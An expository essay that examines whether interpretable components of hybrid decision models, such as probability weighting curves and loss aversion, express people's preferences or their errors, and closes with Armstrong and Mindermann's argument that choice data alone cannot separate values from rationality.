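# Whether interpretable components of hybrid decision models separate preference from error

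## The models, the parameters and the question

A hybrid decision model represents human choice by combining a theory from economics or psychology with a neural network trained on people's choices. The network makes the model flexible, while the theory gives it a few interpretable parts, such as a curve for the weight a person puts on a small probability or the rate at which she discounts later payments. After training, a researcher can use the fitted parts to describe a person or a population.

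Economists and psychologists disagree about whether such a part describes a preference or an error. A preference here is something the person values, so advice or help should serve it. She makes an error when her choices depart from what best serves her preferences. The difference matters for software that acts on people's behalf. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues, 2019) mentions artificial agents "better aligned with human preferences" as one use of a good predictive model of choice. An assistant that confuses the two will either make the person's mistakes for her or overrule her preferences.

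### Choice under risk

The oldest of the theories is expected utility. Take a gamble with outcomes x₁ to xₙ and probabilities p₁ to pₙ, and let u(x) be the utility of an outcome, a number for how much the person values it. The value of the gamble is

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

The shape of u entirely determines a person's attitude to risk. If each extra dollar adds less utility than the last, she prefers a sure $50 to a coin flip that pays $100 or nothing, although both pay $50 on average. If u is a straight line, she cares only about the average.

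This formula uses probabilities unaltered, so raising the chance of a prize from 0 to 5% adds as much value as raising it from 50 to 55%. People do not choose that way. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave 156 money managers two problems. The first offered a choice between a certain $25,000 and a bet on the next day's change in the Dow Jones index. The bet paid $25,000 if the change was below 30 points, nothing if it was 30 to 35 points, and $75,000 if it was larger. The certain sum attracted 68% of the managers. The second problem removed from both options the $25,000 paid when the change was below 30 points. Because this took the same amount from each option, expected utility requires a person to choose as before. However, 77% now preferred the bet on $75,000, and 53% of the managers switched to it after choosing the certain sum in the first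 problem.

A probability weighting function w(p) can accommodate such choices. It replaces the stated probability p when the person values the gamble. Tversky and Kahneman's version has a single parameter, written g here:

w(p) = p^g / (p^g + (1 − p)^g)^(1/g)

With g = 1 the function returns p itself. With g = 0.61, their median estimate for gains, it lies above p for small probabilities, crosses over at about one third, and lies below p from there almost to certainty. The teaching page *Prospect theory* conveys the effect with a draw for $10,000, in which an extra entry raises the chance of winning by five percentage points. Every such entry adds $500 to average winnings, but the added weight depends heavily on where the person starts:

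| Chance of winning rises from | Added weight at g = 0.61 |
|---|---|
| 0 to 5% | 0.13 |
| 5 to 10% | 0.05 |
| 50 to 55% | 0.03 |
| 95 to 100% | 0.21 |

Simply multiplying each utility by the w of that outcome's own probability causes trouble, however. Compare a 10% chance of $100 with a gamble that pays $100 with probability 5% and $99 with probability 5%. The latter is plainly worse. But w(0.05) is 0.132 and w(0.10) only 0.186, so for someone who values money linearly the worse gamble comes out at about $26 and the better one at about $19. The economist John Quiggin's rank-dependent utility (1982) avoids this. Order the outcomes from best (x₁) to worst (xₙ), and give each one the weight

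πᵢ = w(p₁ + … + pᵢ) − w(p₁ + … + pᵢ₋₁)

where the first outcome's weight is just w(p₁). The value of the gamble is then

RDU = π₁u(x₁) + π₂u(x₂) + … + πₙu(xₙ)

The weight of an outcome is the weighted chance of doing at least that well, minus the weighted chance of doing strictly better. The weights add up to 1. In the example, the $99 now gets a weight of 0.055 instead of 0.132, and the worse gamble is valued just below the better one, as it should be.

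Cumulative prospect theory joins these weights to a different account of outcomes. People, on this theory, value gains and losses from a reference point (often what they have now) and not their total wealth. The value function is

v(x) = x^a for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^a for losses

where λ is the loss-aversion parameter. A λ above 1 makes a loss count for more than a gain of the same size. The theory ranks gains from the best downwards and losses from the worst upwards, allows each side its own weighting function, and adds up the weighted values. Tversky and Kahneman estimated the parameters from 25 graduate students, who chose repeatedly between gambles and lists of sure amounts. The median a was 0.88, the median λ was 2.25, and g was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. The loss aversion is easy to see in the raw answers: to accept an even chance of losing $100, the median student wanted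 an even chance of winning $202.

All of this gives a value for each option, and people do not reliably pick the option with the higher value. When the same students priced the same gambles in separate sessions, the prices correlated at only 0.55. Modellers therefore add a noise term. *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) uses the standard one for expected utility and both versions of prospect theory:

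P(choose B over A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(V(B) − V(A)) / T))

At a low "temperature" T the better-valued option nearly always wins. At a high T the choice approaches a coin flip.

### Choice over time

Theories of choice over time have the same structure, with delay in the place of probability. Under exponential discounting, a payment x at a delay of t years is worth x·e^(−rt) today, where r is the discount rate. Present-biased discounting adds one factor, β, to every payment that is not immediate:

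V = x₀ + β(x₁e^(−r) + x₂e^(−2r) + …)

With r = 0.05, an exponential discounter values $100 in a year at about $95. Adding β = 0.7 lowers that value to about $67, while $100 today is still worth $100. This step between "now" and "later" makes such a person's choices reverse as a date draws near. *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice* (2024) cites a 1997 paper by the economist David Laibson for this family of discounting models and treats such discounting as the classical counterpart of prospect theory.

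### What the network adds

A hybrid model combines these formulas with a neural network. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, describe one that keeps the theory's overall formula but leaves the shape of u or w open. One network takes in a sum of money and returns a utility, another takes in a probability and returns a weight, and training adjusts both until the predicted choice rates come close to the observed ones. Wang, Mo and Zhao (2020), in *Theory-based residual neural networks*, set the value of an option to (1 − d) times the theory's value plus d times the network's, with d between 0 and 1. They built one version on prospect theory and another on present-biased discounting. If the best predictions come at a small d, the theory already captured most of the behaviour. Bourgin and colleagues trained a network first on the predictions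 of a psychological model and then on human data. The theory still influences that network, but there is no separate weighting function to inspect, so the network's predictions matter less here than the components of the other designs.

Researchers call the parts of a hybrid model interpretable because each has one role in the formula. The function w takes only a probability as input, so anyone can plot it, compare it with the straight line w(p) = p, and see which chances a person overweights. A λ of 2 means the same thing from one study to the next, whereas a single connection inside an ordinary network has no such meaning because its effect depends on thousands of others. Wang and colleagues let λ, the curvature of value and the weighting parameter vary with a person's social and economic circumstances, so that one can ask who is more loss averse. But "interpretable" in this sense means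 only that the part's role in producing choices is clear, which doesn't settle whether the person would be better off without it.

### The ticket

A small example makes the difficulty concrete. Suppose that a fitted model describes a woman who values money linearly, so that u(x) = x, and whose weighting parameter is g = 0.61. Someone offers her a ticket with a 5% chance of $100. The calculation runs:

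- 0.05^0.61 is about 0.161, and 0.95^0.61 is about 0.969.
- Their sum, 1.130, raised to the power 1/0.61, is about 1.222.
- So w(0.05) = 0.161 / 1.222, or about 0.13.

She values the ticket at about $13 and buys it for $8. (The example leaves out noise and loss aversion, and counts the price as a plain cost.)

Whether she did well depends on whether the weighting is her preference or an error. If it is her preference, she paid $8 for something worth $13 to her and gained about $5. If it is an error, she values the money itself, and she overpaid by $3 for a ticket that brings in $5 on average. An adviser who knows every number in the model still needs to know which is right before telling her whether to buy. The distinction changes the advice only at prices between $5, the ticket's average payout, and $13, its value with the weighting. At $4 the ticket is a good buy either way, and at $15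 she would decline it herself.

She is typical of Tversky and Kahneman's students, whose median price for the same gamble was $14. The pattern doesn't seem to come from carelessness over small or imaginary stakes. Tversky and Kahneman also report an experiment by Steven Kachelmeier and Mohamed Shehata in which master's students in Beijing could earn about three times their normal monthly income in one session, and still priced a 5% chance of a prize at three times its average payout. High stakes should remove slips of attention, but not a mistake that people cannot see or a real liking for long shots, so the result fits either reading of the ticket.

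### Three questions about a fitted model

It is easy to slide from "the model fits" to "this is what she wants". Three separate questions lie along the way:

- Does the model predict what people choose?
- Do the data fix its parameters uniquely?
- Does a parameter express a value or a mistake?

Prediction is the easiest to check, since a researcher can hold back some choices and see how well the model predicts them. *Random Exploration is Random* (2026) compared a small standard model with several neural networks on a task in which people repeatedly choose between options they know to varying degrees. On a measure of fit where 0 means no better than a baseline without predictors, the standard model reached 0.217 and the networks between 0.312 and 0.385. Some of the behaviour captured by the standard model's noise term was therefore regular, but the model could not represent it. Poor prediction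 affects how the components should be read, since a large noise term can be a sign of a poor model as much as of an erratic person. But in the ticket example, even good prediction cannot show whether she is indulging a taste or making a mistake, because the forecast is that she will buy at $8 in either case.

A model can also predict well without identifying its parameters. Mullainathan and Spiess (2017), in *Machine Learning*, stress that machine learning solves a different problem from econometrics, prediction rather than parameter estimation. In the ticket example, a woman who takes probabilities at face value but has the utility function u(x) = x^1.48, so that each further dollar is worth more to her than the last, would also price the ticket at about $13. From that price alone, nobody could tell the two women apart. *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function* (2025) faces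 this problem with data on the prices of gambles, because each price reflects both utility and weighting. It first applies the utility function to the prices to recover the weights they imply.

A better experiment is often enough to tell the explanations apart. If both women are offered a 95% chance of $100, the one with the weighting function values it at about $79 and the other at about $97. (Tversky and Kahneman's students said $78.) In other cases, the questions themselves make the parameters impossible to separate. When every outcome is a loss, λ multiplies all the values alike, so doubling both λ and the temperature T leaves every predicted choice unchanged. For this reason, *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), which compares the risky choices of people and language models, drops the separate loss-aversion parameter from its main model. Wang and colleagues warn that if a theory and a network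 are trained at the same time, the network may fit patterns that the theory could have explained, so they prefer to fit the theory first. The estimated λ or g therefore depends partly on the order of training.

Even if the model predicts the woman's choices perfectly, and plenty of varied data leave g = 0.61 as the only possible estimate, it is still unclear whether she gained $5 or wasted $3 on her $8 ticket. That depends on whether the parameter expresses a value or a mistake, which is the subject here.

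The theories alone do not answer the question. Tversky and Kahneman proposed prospect theory as "a descriptive, not a normative, theory", meaning that it describes how people choose, not how they should. Expected utility is used both to describe behaviour and as a standard for judging it. In an article on framing, Tversky and Kahneman say that its axioms provide criteria for the rationality of choices. Someone who adopts that standard can readily classify each component. Expected utility allows u to have almost any shape, so a strong dislike of risk that comes from the curve of u counts as taste, while any departure of w(p) from p counts as a fault. Someone who takes rank-dependent utility as the standard would count neither as a fault. The two could agree on every estimate in the model and still give the woman opposite advice about the ticket.

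## What a hybrid model's components show about people

The data used to fit a hybrid model record what people chose, but not which choices they later regretted or would defend. Anything the model's components show about preference and error must therefore come from the shape of the fitted curves, how those curves change between problems, or an assumption the modeller adds.

### Curves that move with the problem

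Learning a curve from scratch takes a lot of data, and until 2019 the largest collections covered fewer than 300 choice problems. Bourgin and colleagues, whose stated aim was better prediction, gathered more than 240,000 judgments on over 13,000 problems, each a choice between two gambles. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay.

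In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) analysed 9,831 of these problems and let networks learn the components. They started from strict theories and relaxed the constraints step by step. The last column below gives the share of problems for which each model predicted the more popular gamble.

| Model | What the networks can learn | Correct |
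|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | One utility function | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory | One utility function and one weighting function | 82.33% |
| Mixture of theories | Two of each, blended according to the problem | 84.15% |
| Unconstrained network | Any link between the two gambles and the choice | 84.81% |

The single weighting function in the second row overweights medium to low probabilities, but much less than in most applications of prospect theory. Peterson and colleagues attribute this partly to their wider range of problems. If so, the size of the overweighting depends partly on which gambles the researcher offers.

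Expected utility and prospect theory both value each gamble on its own. Prediction improved most when Peterson and colleagues let the value of one gamble depend on the other. The unconstrained network does this best, but it has no readable parts, so they built the mixture of theories to reproduce its behaviour in a readable form. One of its two utility functions treats gains and losses alike, while the other shows loss aversion. One weighting function is a straight line and the other overweights low probabilities. A network takes in both gambles and returns a number m between 0 and 1, which sets the blend:

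w(p) = m·p + (1 − m)·w₂(p)

where w₂ is the curved function. A second network does the same for utility.

Suppose w₂ is the curve of the woman with the lottery ticket. She values a 5% chance of $100 at $5 when m = 1, about $9 when m = 0.5, and about $13 when m = 0. In the fitted model, the worst possible outcome and the number of possible losses best predict which weighting function applies. These depend on both gambles, so changing the alternative can change how much she values the same ticket.

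Such a component is hard to read as one stable taste, because if w measured how much a person likes long shots, a possible loss in the other gamble shouldn't alter it. She might still have a preference that involves the alternative. Someone who hates regret, for example, cares about what she gave up, so it would be no mistake for her to value a gamble differently depending on the other option. The shifting is also a problem for reading the component as error. To remove the bias, an adviser must decide which of the two functions is unbiased, and the straight line is the obvious candidate only for someone who already takes expected utility as the standard.

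Averaging over people with different but stable tastes might also produce some of the movement. It doesn't seem to explain all of it, because the mixture also predicted individuals better than prospect theory did after Peterson and colleagues tuned both to each participant (average squared error 0.058 against 0.063). They don't claim that any of the four functions is the correct one to use when choosing, and they write that turning their descriptive theory into a normative one may require human ingenuity.

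### The same choices without a weighting function

A model can also predict a liking for long shots without a weighting function. Ido Erev and colleagues published one such model, BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools), in 2017. In the version that *How Many Mechanisms?* (2026) describes, a simulated person values a gamble by adding up an estimate of its average payoff, the mean of one to three imagined outcomes, and random noise. She may imagine outcomes according to their true probabilities, treat them all as equally likely, attend to whether payoffs are positive or negative, or expect the worst.

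For the ticket, sampling by the true probabilities produces the $100 one time in twenty, while sampling as if both outcomes were equally likely produces it half the time and makes the ticket look much better than its average payout. This looks more like a misjudgment than a curve labelled w(p) does, although both can lead to the same purchase. But the modeller still chooses the label. Bourgin and colleagues call the four mechanisms, which include avoiding immediate regret, "behavioral tendencies" in one paragraph and "psychological biases" in the next. A person may well want to avoid regret or guard against the worst case.

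BEAST predicts well. In *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning*, Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2019) compared it with older theories on 48 new problems with stated probabilities and no feedback. BEAST's squared error was 0.0100, compared with 0.0198 for cumulative prospect theory with a noise term, though BEAST had some extra training data. They also ran an open competition to predict choices between gambles, which drew 20 submissions. The winner used gradient boosting, a machine-learning method that adds up many small decision trees, with BEAST's predictions and features built from BEAST's mechanisms as inputs. An entry based heavily on BEAST, without any machine learning, came second and did not predict significantly worse than the winner. The only submission that used no behavioural theory came 16th.

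The winning model is now called BEAST-GB. In their 2025 journal article, *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning*, Plonsky and colleagues report that it predicts better than dozens of earlier behavioural models and neural networks with plenty of training data. It also generalises to experimental settings it was not trained on. They claim better prediction and a better understanding of behaviour, and say that the hybrid helped them improve BEAST itself. BEAST-GB is interpretable mostly through its similarity to BEAST. The 2019 paper calls a direct analysis of its mechanics impractical because it has 38 input features. But its predictions correlate at 0.963 with those of BEAST, so one can explain most of them by pointing to BEAST's mechanisms. These are explanations of the model's predictions, so they show only indirectly why a person makes a purchase.

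Plonsky and colleagues also argue from BEAST's success that we should reconsider the classical assumption that people understand and believe the probabilities they are told. The woman may think her chance with the ticket is better than 5%. If so, she has no special liking for long shots and reasons correctly from what she believes, and the adviser should correct her belief and leave her attitude to risk alone. A fitted w(0.05) of 0.13 does not distinguish this case from the others.

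### Behaviour that became noise

The network that predicts best on one data set may have learned something peculiar to it. Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, checked this by training networks on one set of choices and testing them on another. A network trained on choices that students made in Israeli laboratories had a squared error, multiplied by 100, of 0.53 on new laboratory problems and 2.77 on the online problems of Bourgin and colleagues. Networks trained on the online data also did worse when tested on the laboratory problems.

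The two groups differed most when one gamble was clearly better. The clearest case is dominance, where one gamble offers at least as good a chance of reaching every payoff level, and a better chance of reaching some. Thomas and colleagues give this example:

- Gamble A pays $12, $14 or $96 with probabilities 5%, 5% and 90%.
- Gamble B pays $12, $90 or $96 with probabilities 10%, 5% and 85%.

Gamble A gives a better chance of at least $14 and of at least $96, and the same chance of at least $90. In 95% of the laboratory problems with a dominant gamble, participants chose it 84% to 100% of the time. Online, the range was 62% to 97%.

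Thomas and colleagues suspected that the online participants made noisier choices. To model this, they multiplied the log-odds of the laboratory network's prediction p, ln(p/(1 − p)), by a factor f, which pulls the prediction towards 50% when f is below 1. They then assumed that some share of participants guessed. Fitting f and the guessing share to the online data gave 0.62 and 27.6%. If 95% of laboratory participants would choose a gamble, the factor lowers this to about 86%, and guessing lowers it further to about 76%. A laboratory rate of 70% becomes about 59% after both adjustments.

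Adding these two numbers to the laboratory network reduced its error on new online problems from 2.77 to 1.53. A network of the same design trained only on the online data had an error of 1.30. Random choice could therefore account for much of what the online networks had learned, which had looked like a discovery about how people value gambles.

Peterson and colleagues found that, with enough data, the older form of prospect theory predicted choices slightly better than the cumulative form. Only the older form allows a person to value a dominated gamble more highly than the gamble that dominates it. If many choices of dominated gambles were noise, part of the older form's advantage may have come from its weighting function fitting that noise.

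Thomas and colleagues moved behaviour from the part of the model that describes value to the part that describes noise because the result fitted better. Their data showed what proportion of people chose each gamble, but not what the participants were thinking. The move is easy to accept for dominated gambles because hardly anyone has a reason to want the worse gamble, but this is an assumption about what people want that did not come from the fit. The factor f also applies to every other problem, including those where a 70 to 30 split might reflect real differences in taste.

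Even calling the factor "noise" goes beyond the data. In the choice rule from the previous section, the log-odds of choosing B over A are (V(B) − V(A)) / T. Multiplying them by 0.62 is equivalent to raising the temperature T by 60%, which suggests less precise choice, or to shrinking every difference in value to 62% of its size, which suggests that people care less about the money. The second reading is plausible for participants who earned 75 cents plus a bonus. Thomas and colleagues treat decision noise and limited computational precision as equivalent descriptions of the factor. They also doubt that the laboratory is a gold standard, because laboratory participants often fail to follow instructions too, and in one comparison online workers did better on an attention check.

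### Where the modeller attaches the network

Peterson and colleagues let utility and weighting vary with the problem. Some of the same researchers later let other components vary in a study of two-player games. For *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (2024; journal version 2025), Zhu, Peterson and colleagues collected 93,460 decisions in 2,416 games. In each game, a player picks one of two moves, and the payoff depends on what the opponent picks.

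Their model has one parameter each for the player's own noise, how many steps ahead she reasons about the opponent, how noisy she thinks the opponent is, and her risk aversion. They scored models on a scale where random play gets 0% and an unconstrained network gets 100%. Nash equilibrium, the standard theory in which each player responds perfectly to the other, scored 24%. A model with noise, one step of reasoning and risk aversion, all fixed across games, scored 82%. When networks set the two noise parameters and the depth of reasoning separately for each game, the score rose to 97%.

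Zhu and colleagues conclude that people's ability to find the best move depends on how complex the game is. They offer this as an explanation as well as a prediction, and it attributes the variation in play to ability rather than preference. That attribution is partly built into the model, because they did not let risk aversion vary from game to game. But they also have evidence beyond the choices themselves. In a follow-up experiment, an index of complexity that they built from the games' features correlated with response times (0.23) and with how unsure players were that they had chosen well (0.24). These correlations are small, but they bear on whether the variation reflects ability or preference in a way that a better fit does not, because a player who takes longer and doubts her own move is more plausibly struggling than expressing a preference.

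Papers on other recent hybrids differ in how much they claim about the mind. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025), which adds BEAST to language models, aims for accuracy and interpretability. *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* offers a "predictive yet interpretable" model of learning from rewards. In *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026) claim that their approach provides both prediction and psychological insight. They train a network to imitate a Bayesian model, which starts from prior beliefs and updates them by the rules of probability, and then train the network further on human answers.

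One of their tasks asks people to guess which numbers a hidden program will produce. On new sets of numbers, the hybrid's predictions correlated at 0.81 with people's answers, compared with 0.66 for the original Bayesian model. Given the numbers 66 and 78, the Bayesian model favours "multiples of 6", a rule that most people miss or find unconvincing. They may be reasoning badly, or reasoning well from a prior belief that such rules are rare. The second stage of training can change the prior beliefs, the link between rules and evidence, or the logic of inference itself, so a better fit does not show which explanation is right. It can therefore be hard to separate a standard of reasoning from departures from it even when people are not expressing preferences about outcomes.

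Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, come closest to a claim about values. They want AI systems to follow models of how people actually decide, and they criticise Bourgin and colleagues for pursuing accuracy over faithfulness to how people think. They test their model on choices about which of two patients should receive a kidney. The model applies a learned rule to each fact about a patient, then combines the results. In an earlier study of such decisions, some participants considered only whether a patient had any dependants, not how many. A faithful model would reproduce that rule. These participants may believe that the number doesn't matter, or they may care about it but ignore it to save effort. In the second case, an AI system that copies the rule would repeat an omission they might regret.

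Cousins and colleagues acknowledge that their axioms are partly prescriptive and partly descriptive. One axiom requires that the order in which the two patients appear not affect the choice. This is sensible for allocating kidneys, but it means the model cannot represent a person who favours whoever comes first, so any such habit in the data becomes prediction error. Cousins and colleagues chose this requirement by judgment before they fitted any model, and they add that violating the axioms is not necessarily a critical failure of human reasoning.

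### What good prediction supports

A successful hybrid model condenses thousands of choices into a few curves and numbers that predict choices on new problems. This rules out many theories of how people choose. It also gives advisers something definite to interpret, but two advisers can interpret it differently, and the model's accuracy does not show which of them is right. In the mixture of theories, one adviser may take the straight weighting line as the woman's preference and the curved one as a bias, set m to 1 for every problem, and tell her not to pay $8 for the ticket. Another may take the shifts in m as part of what she cares about and let her buy the ticket whenever the model's value for it is above its price.

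## The argument that choices cannot separate values from rationality

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of data about choices can settle a disagreement like the two advisers' over the ticket. They were writing about inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that tries to infer people's preferences from their behaviour. Their framework covers behaviour of any kind, including choices between gambles.

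### Planners and reward functions

A person meets a series of situations, or states, and takes one action in each. Armstrong and Mindermann describe her with three objects:

- Her policy π lists the action she takes in every possible state.
- Her reward function R gives each action in each state a number between −1 and 1, for how much she values it.
- Her planner p takes in a reward function and returns a policy. It contains all her reasoning, including any biases.

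A planner p and a reward function R are compatible with her policy π if p(R) = π, meaning that a person with those values and that way of reasoning would act exactly as she does. Each compatible pair is a decomposition of her behaviour into values and rationality, and the observer has to find the right one.

Armstrong and Mindermann make this as easy as possible for the observer. He knows her whole policy, including what she would do in situations that never come up. He can therefore predict everything she does, and watching her for longer would teach him nothing. (Their policies always pick the same action in the same state, though they note that the framework can also represent random-looking choices.)

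The first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner produces π from R. The proof is that a planner can ignore R and always return π. A person's behaviour therefore cannot rule out any reward function. It also rules out few planners, since any planner that can produce π from some reward function remains possible.

Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial. A planner that ignores what the person wants is implausible, but an observer needs some view of how people reason to reject it, and can't get that view from the choices. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this with David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise.

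They also consider how badly an assistant could do when it acts for someone whose reward function it doesn't know. Its regret is the value it fails to deliver:

Regret of π under R = (best achievable value under R) − (value of π under R)

For any policy the assistant follows, some reward function gives it a regret at least half as large as the maximum possible across all policies and reward functions. In a single choice between buying and declining, where one is worth 1 and the other −1, the largest possible regret is 2. An assistant that always buys has this regret if declining is the better choice. One that flips a coin has a regret of 1 either way, and no other strategy has a better worst case. The bound describes only the worst case when no reward function has been ruled out, so it doesn't imply that an ordinary assistant would do this badly.

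Tom Everitt and colleagues had proved the bound in 2017 for agents that receive a corrupted reward signal, so one peer reviewer for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2018) saw little novelty in this part of the paper. The reviewer advised Armstrong and Mindermann to emphasise their result about simple explanations instead.

### The ticket buyer, decomposed three ways

For the woman with the ticket, each state is an offer of a chance q to win X dollars for c dollars. Her policy is to buy whenever w(q)·X is above c, with g = 0.61. At least three pairs produce this policy.

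- The misweighting pair: her reward is money, and her planner treats a 5% chance as if it were 13%.
- The taste pair: buying is worth w(q)·X − c to her, declining is worth 0, and her planner simply picks the action with the higher reward. The framework allows this because R can depend on the state, which includes the stated chance.
- The negated pair: she wants to lose money, and her planner is the misweighting planner with the sign of its input reversed. It turns a wish to lose money into the behaviour of someone who wants to gain it.

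The negated planner −p is defined by (−p)(R) = p(−R). Given the reward −R, it returns p(−(−R)) = p(R), which is the original policy.

A helper who accepted one of these pairs, and did whatever best served its reward function, would give this advice about the 5% chance of $100:

| Price | Her own choice | Misweighting pair | Taste pair | Negated pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | buy | buy | buy | decline |
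| $8 | buy | decline | buy | buy |
| $15 | decline | decline | decline | buy |

All three pairs predict the same choices. Adding noise doesn't separate them, because each planner can apply the same choice rule to the same weighted values. With a temperature of T = 2, all three give her a 93% chance of buying at $8, and their probabilities also match for every other offer. The blog post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that when two theories make identical predictions, no data can change their relative probability. An observer who starts out thinking the misweighting pair is twice as likely as the taste pair will still think so after a million purchases.

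Few people would take the negated pair seriously, and the observer can exclude it by assuming that the woman prefers more money to less. Economists use such assumptions too. *Preference Identification* (2018) proves that even when a person chooses by one continuous preference, the preferences that fit any finite number of her choices can be completely wrong. As the number of choices grows, they can approach total indifference between all the options. If the researcher assumes that she always ranks more above less, and considers only preferences that do the same, the fitted preferences converge on hers. But assuming that the woman prefers more money doesn't help the two advisers, because she does so in both the misweighting pair and the taste pair.

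### Why a preference for simple explanations is not enough

Many theories fit any set of data, and scientists usually respond by preferring the simplest. This is Occam's razor. One might hope that strange decompositions such as the negated pair are complicated and that sensible ones are simple. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity as Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the object. They then construct three "degenerate" pairs, all compatible with the policy:

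| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the ticket buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and returns π | 0 for every action | She wants nothing and buys by rote |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | She wants only to act exactly as she does |
| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | She dislikes everything she does and always picks what she likes least |

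All three degenerate pairs are within a small constant c of the simplest compatible pair in complexity. Any program that outputs a compatible pair needs only one more instruction, "apply p to R", to output the policy, so the shortest program for the policy is at most slightly longer than the shortest program for any compatible pair. A program that outputs the policy, in turn, needs only a few more instructions to output any of the degenerate pairs.

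The negated pair is even easier to build, since adding just two minus signs to a program for any pair makes it output the opposite pair. So even if a sensible decomposition were the simplest of all, one with exactly opposite values would be almost as simple.

Both results assume a programming language in which these few instructions are short. Occam's razor would work in a language designed so that the character "0" stands for the sensible pair and every other pair requires a very long program. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that the instructions add at most c, for some c that seems intuitively low. They acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

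The size of c also matters because, under a standard preference for simplicity, each extra bit of program halves a pair's probability. A difference of only ten bits makes the shorter pair about a thousand times as likely as the longer, but the proof does not show that the sensible pair is shorter. The reviewer who doubted the novelty of the regret bound also asked for an upper limit on the corresponding constant in the submitted version.

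Armstrong and Mindermann also claim that sensible decompositions are more complex than the degenerate ones, so Occam's razor would favour the wrong answer. They present this as a conjecture and support it with qualitative arguments. One is that a sensible pair contains a lot of numerical detail about bias. In experiments on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair has to capture the size of that bias in each case, whereas the degenerate pairs imply either no error or the same error at every step.

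Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that whether a decomposition is sensible depends on who is judging. The Allais paradox, like Tversky and Kahneman's bets on the Dow Jones, is a pair of choice problems in which common answers violate expected utility. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky studied it in 1974, people disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. A decomposition that classifies those answers therefore uses information about the judge as well as the choices. Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that people have thought about rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple rule for inferring values from behaviour.

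AI alignment researchers have disputed this conjecture. A sensible pair can be complex and still be the simplest way to produce behaviour as complicated as a human's. If people do act by wanting things and planning how to get them, the shortest program for the policy might contain the sensible pair. The degenerate pairs, which add a few instructions to the policy, would then be slightly longer.

The disagreement is about whether one can easily work out a person's errors from her policy. A sensible pair determines both what she does and which of her actions are mistakes. If there is no short way to compute the mistakes from the policy, the pair must need a longer program than the policy alone. Nobody has found a short way, which is some evidence for the conjecture. The NeurIPS reviewer first called the corresponding assumption strong and unjustified, but found Armstrong and Mindermann's explanation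 convincing after reading their response. The result about the negated pair doesn't depend on the conjecture.

Another objection is that the argument proves too much. Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions, but someone could construct a physics with no initial conditions whose only "law" is a list of everything that happens. Physicists don't conclude from this that Occam's razor is useless. One reply is that a physicist who only wants to predict events can use either version, whereas an adviser needs to separate values from rationality. The post *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* distinguishes ascribing preferences to people in order to satisfy them from predicting what they will do. The reply is incomplete, because physicists also want to know what would have happened under other conditions, which they can't work out from a list of events.

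Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't seem to help much. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that their result still holds if one counts a program's running time as well as its length. The planner that ignores its reward, for example, runs about as fast as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but one could then divide the states into two groups and use a different degenerate pair in each.

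### Why a hybrid model still returns one answer

A fitted hybrid model gives a single estimate of g, without listing rival decompositions, because the theory built into the model excludes nearly all planners. The theory requires that people value options by a certain formula and tend to choose the option with the higher value.

The fraction in the choice rule, (V(B) − V(A)) / T, shows one of these exclusions. Reversing the sign of every value and of T leaves the fraction unchanged, so the model predicts the same choices for a person with the opposite values and a negative T. Nobody reports such a fit, because modellers require T to be positive. In effect, they assume that people tend to choose what they value, which is very plausible but not something they learned from the data.

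Even when the data determine g, the formula doesn't determine whether w belongs to the planner or to the reward function. The modeller assigns it to the planner by calling the curve a bias, or to the reward function by calling it an attitude to risk. Peterson and colleagues' unconstrained network has no components to assign in this way, because without a theory it is a policy with no decomposition.

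*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) gives a formal example of how specific the assumption has to be. It studies people who decide, perhaps suboptimally, from uncertain evidence. A researcher who knows which set of decision rules a person considers, such as all rules that ignore certain facts, can recover her preferences from enough decisions. But if he assumes only that her decisions are close to optimal, even unlimited data are not enough. Methods that learn biases from behaviour also need a more specific assumption than that people are roughly rational.

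Even the noise term has no fixed meaning. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare how economists and machine-learning researchers infer preferences from sequences of choices. Both assume that people maximise a reward, and both arrive at the same formula for choice probabilities, a version of the rule with temperature T. In the economists' models, people always choose what is best for them and their choices look random because the observer cannot see part of their reward, whereas in the machine-learning models people have a direct preference for randomising. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of models of how people travel, makes the general point that claims about behaviour need assumptions as well as predictive fit.

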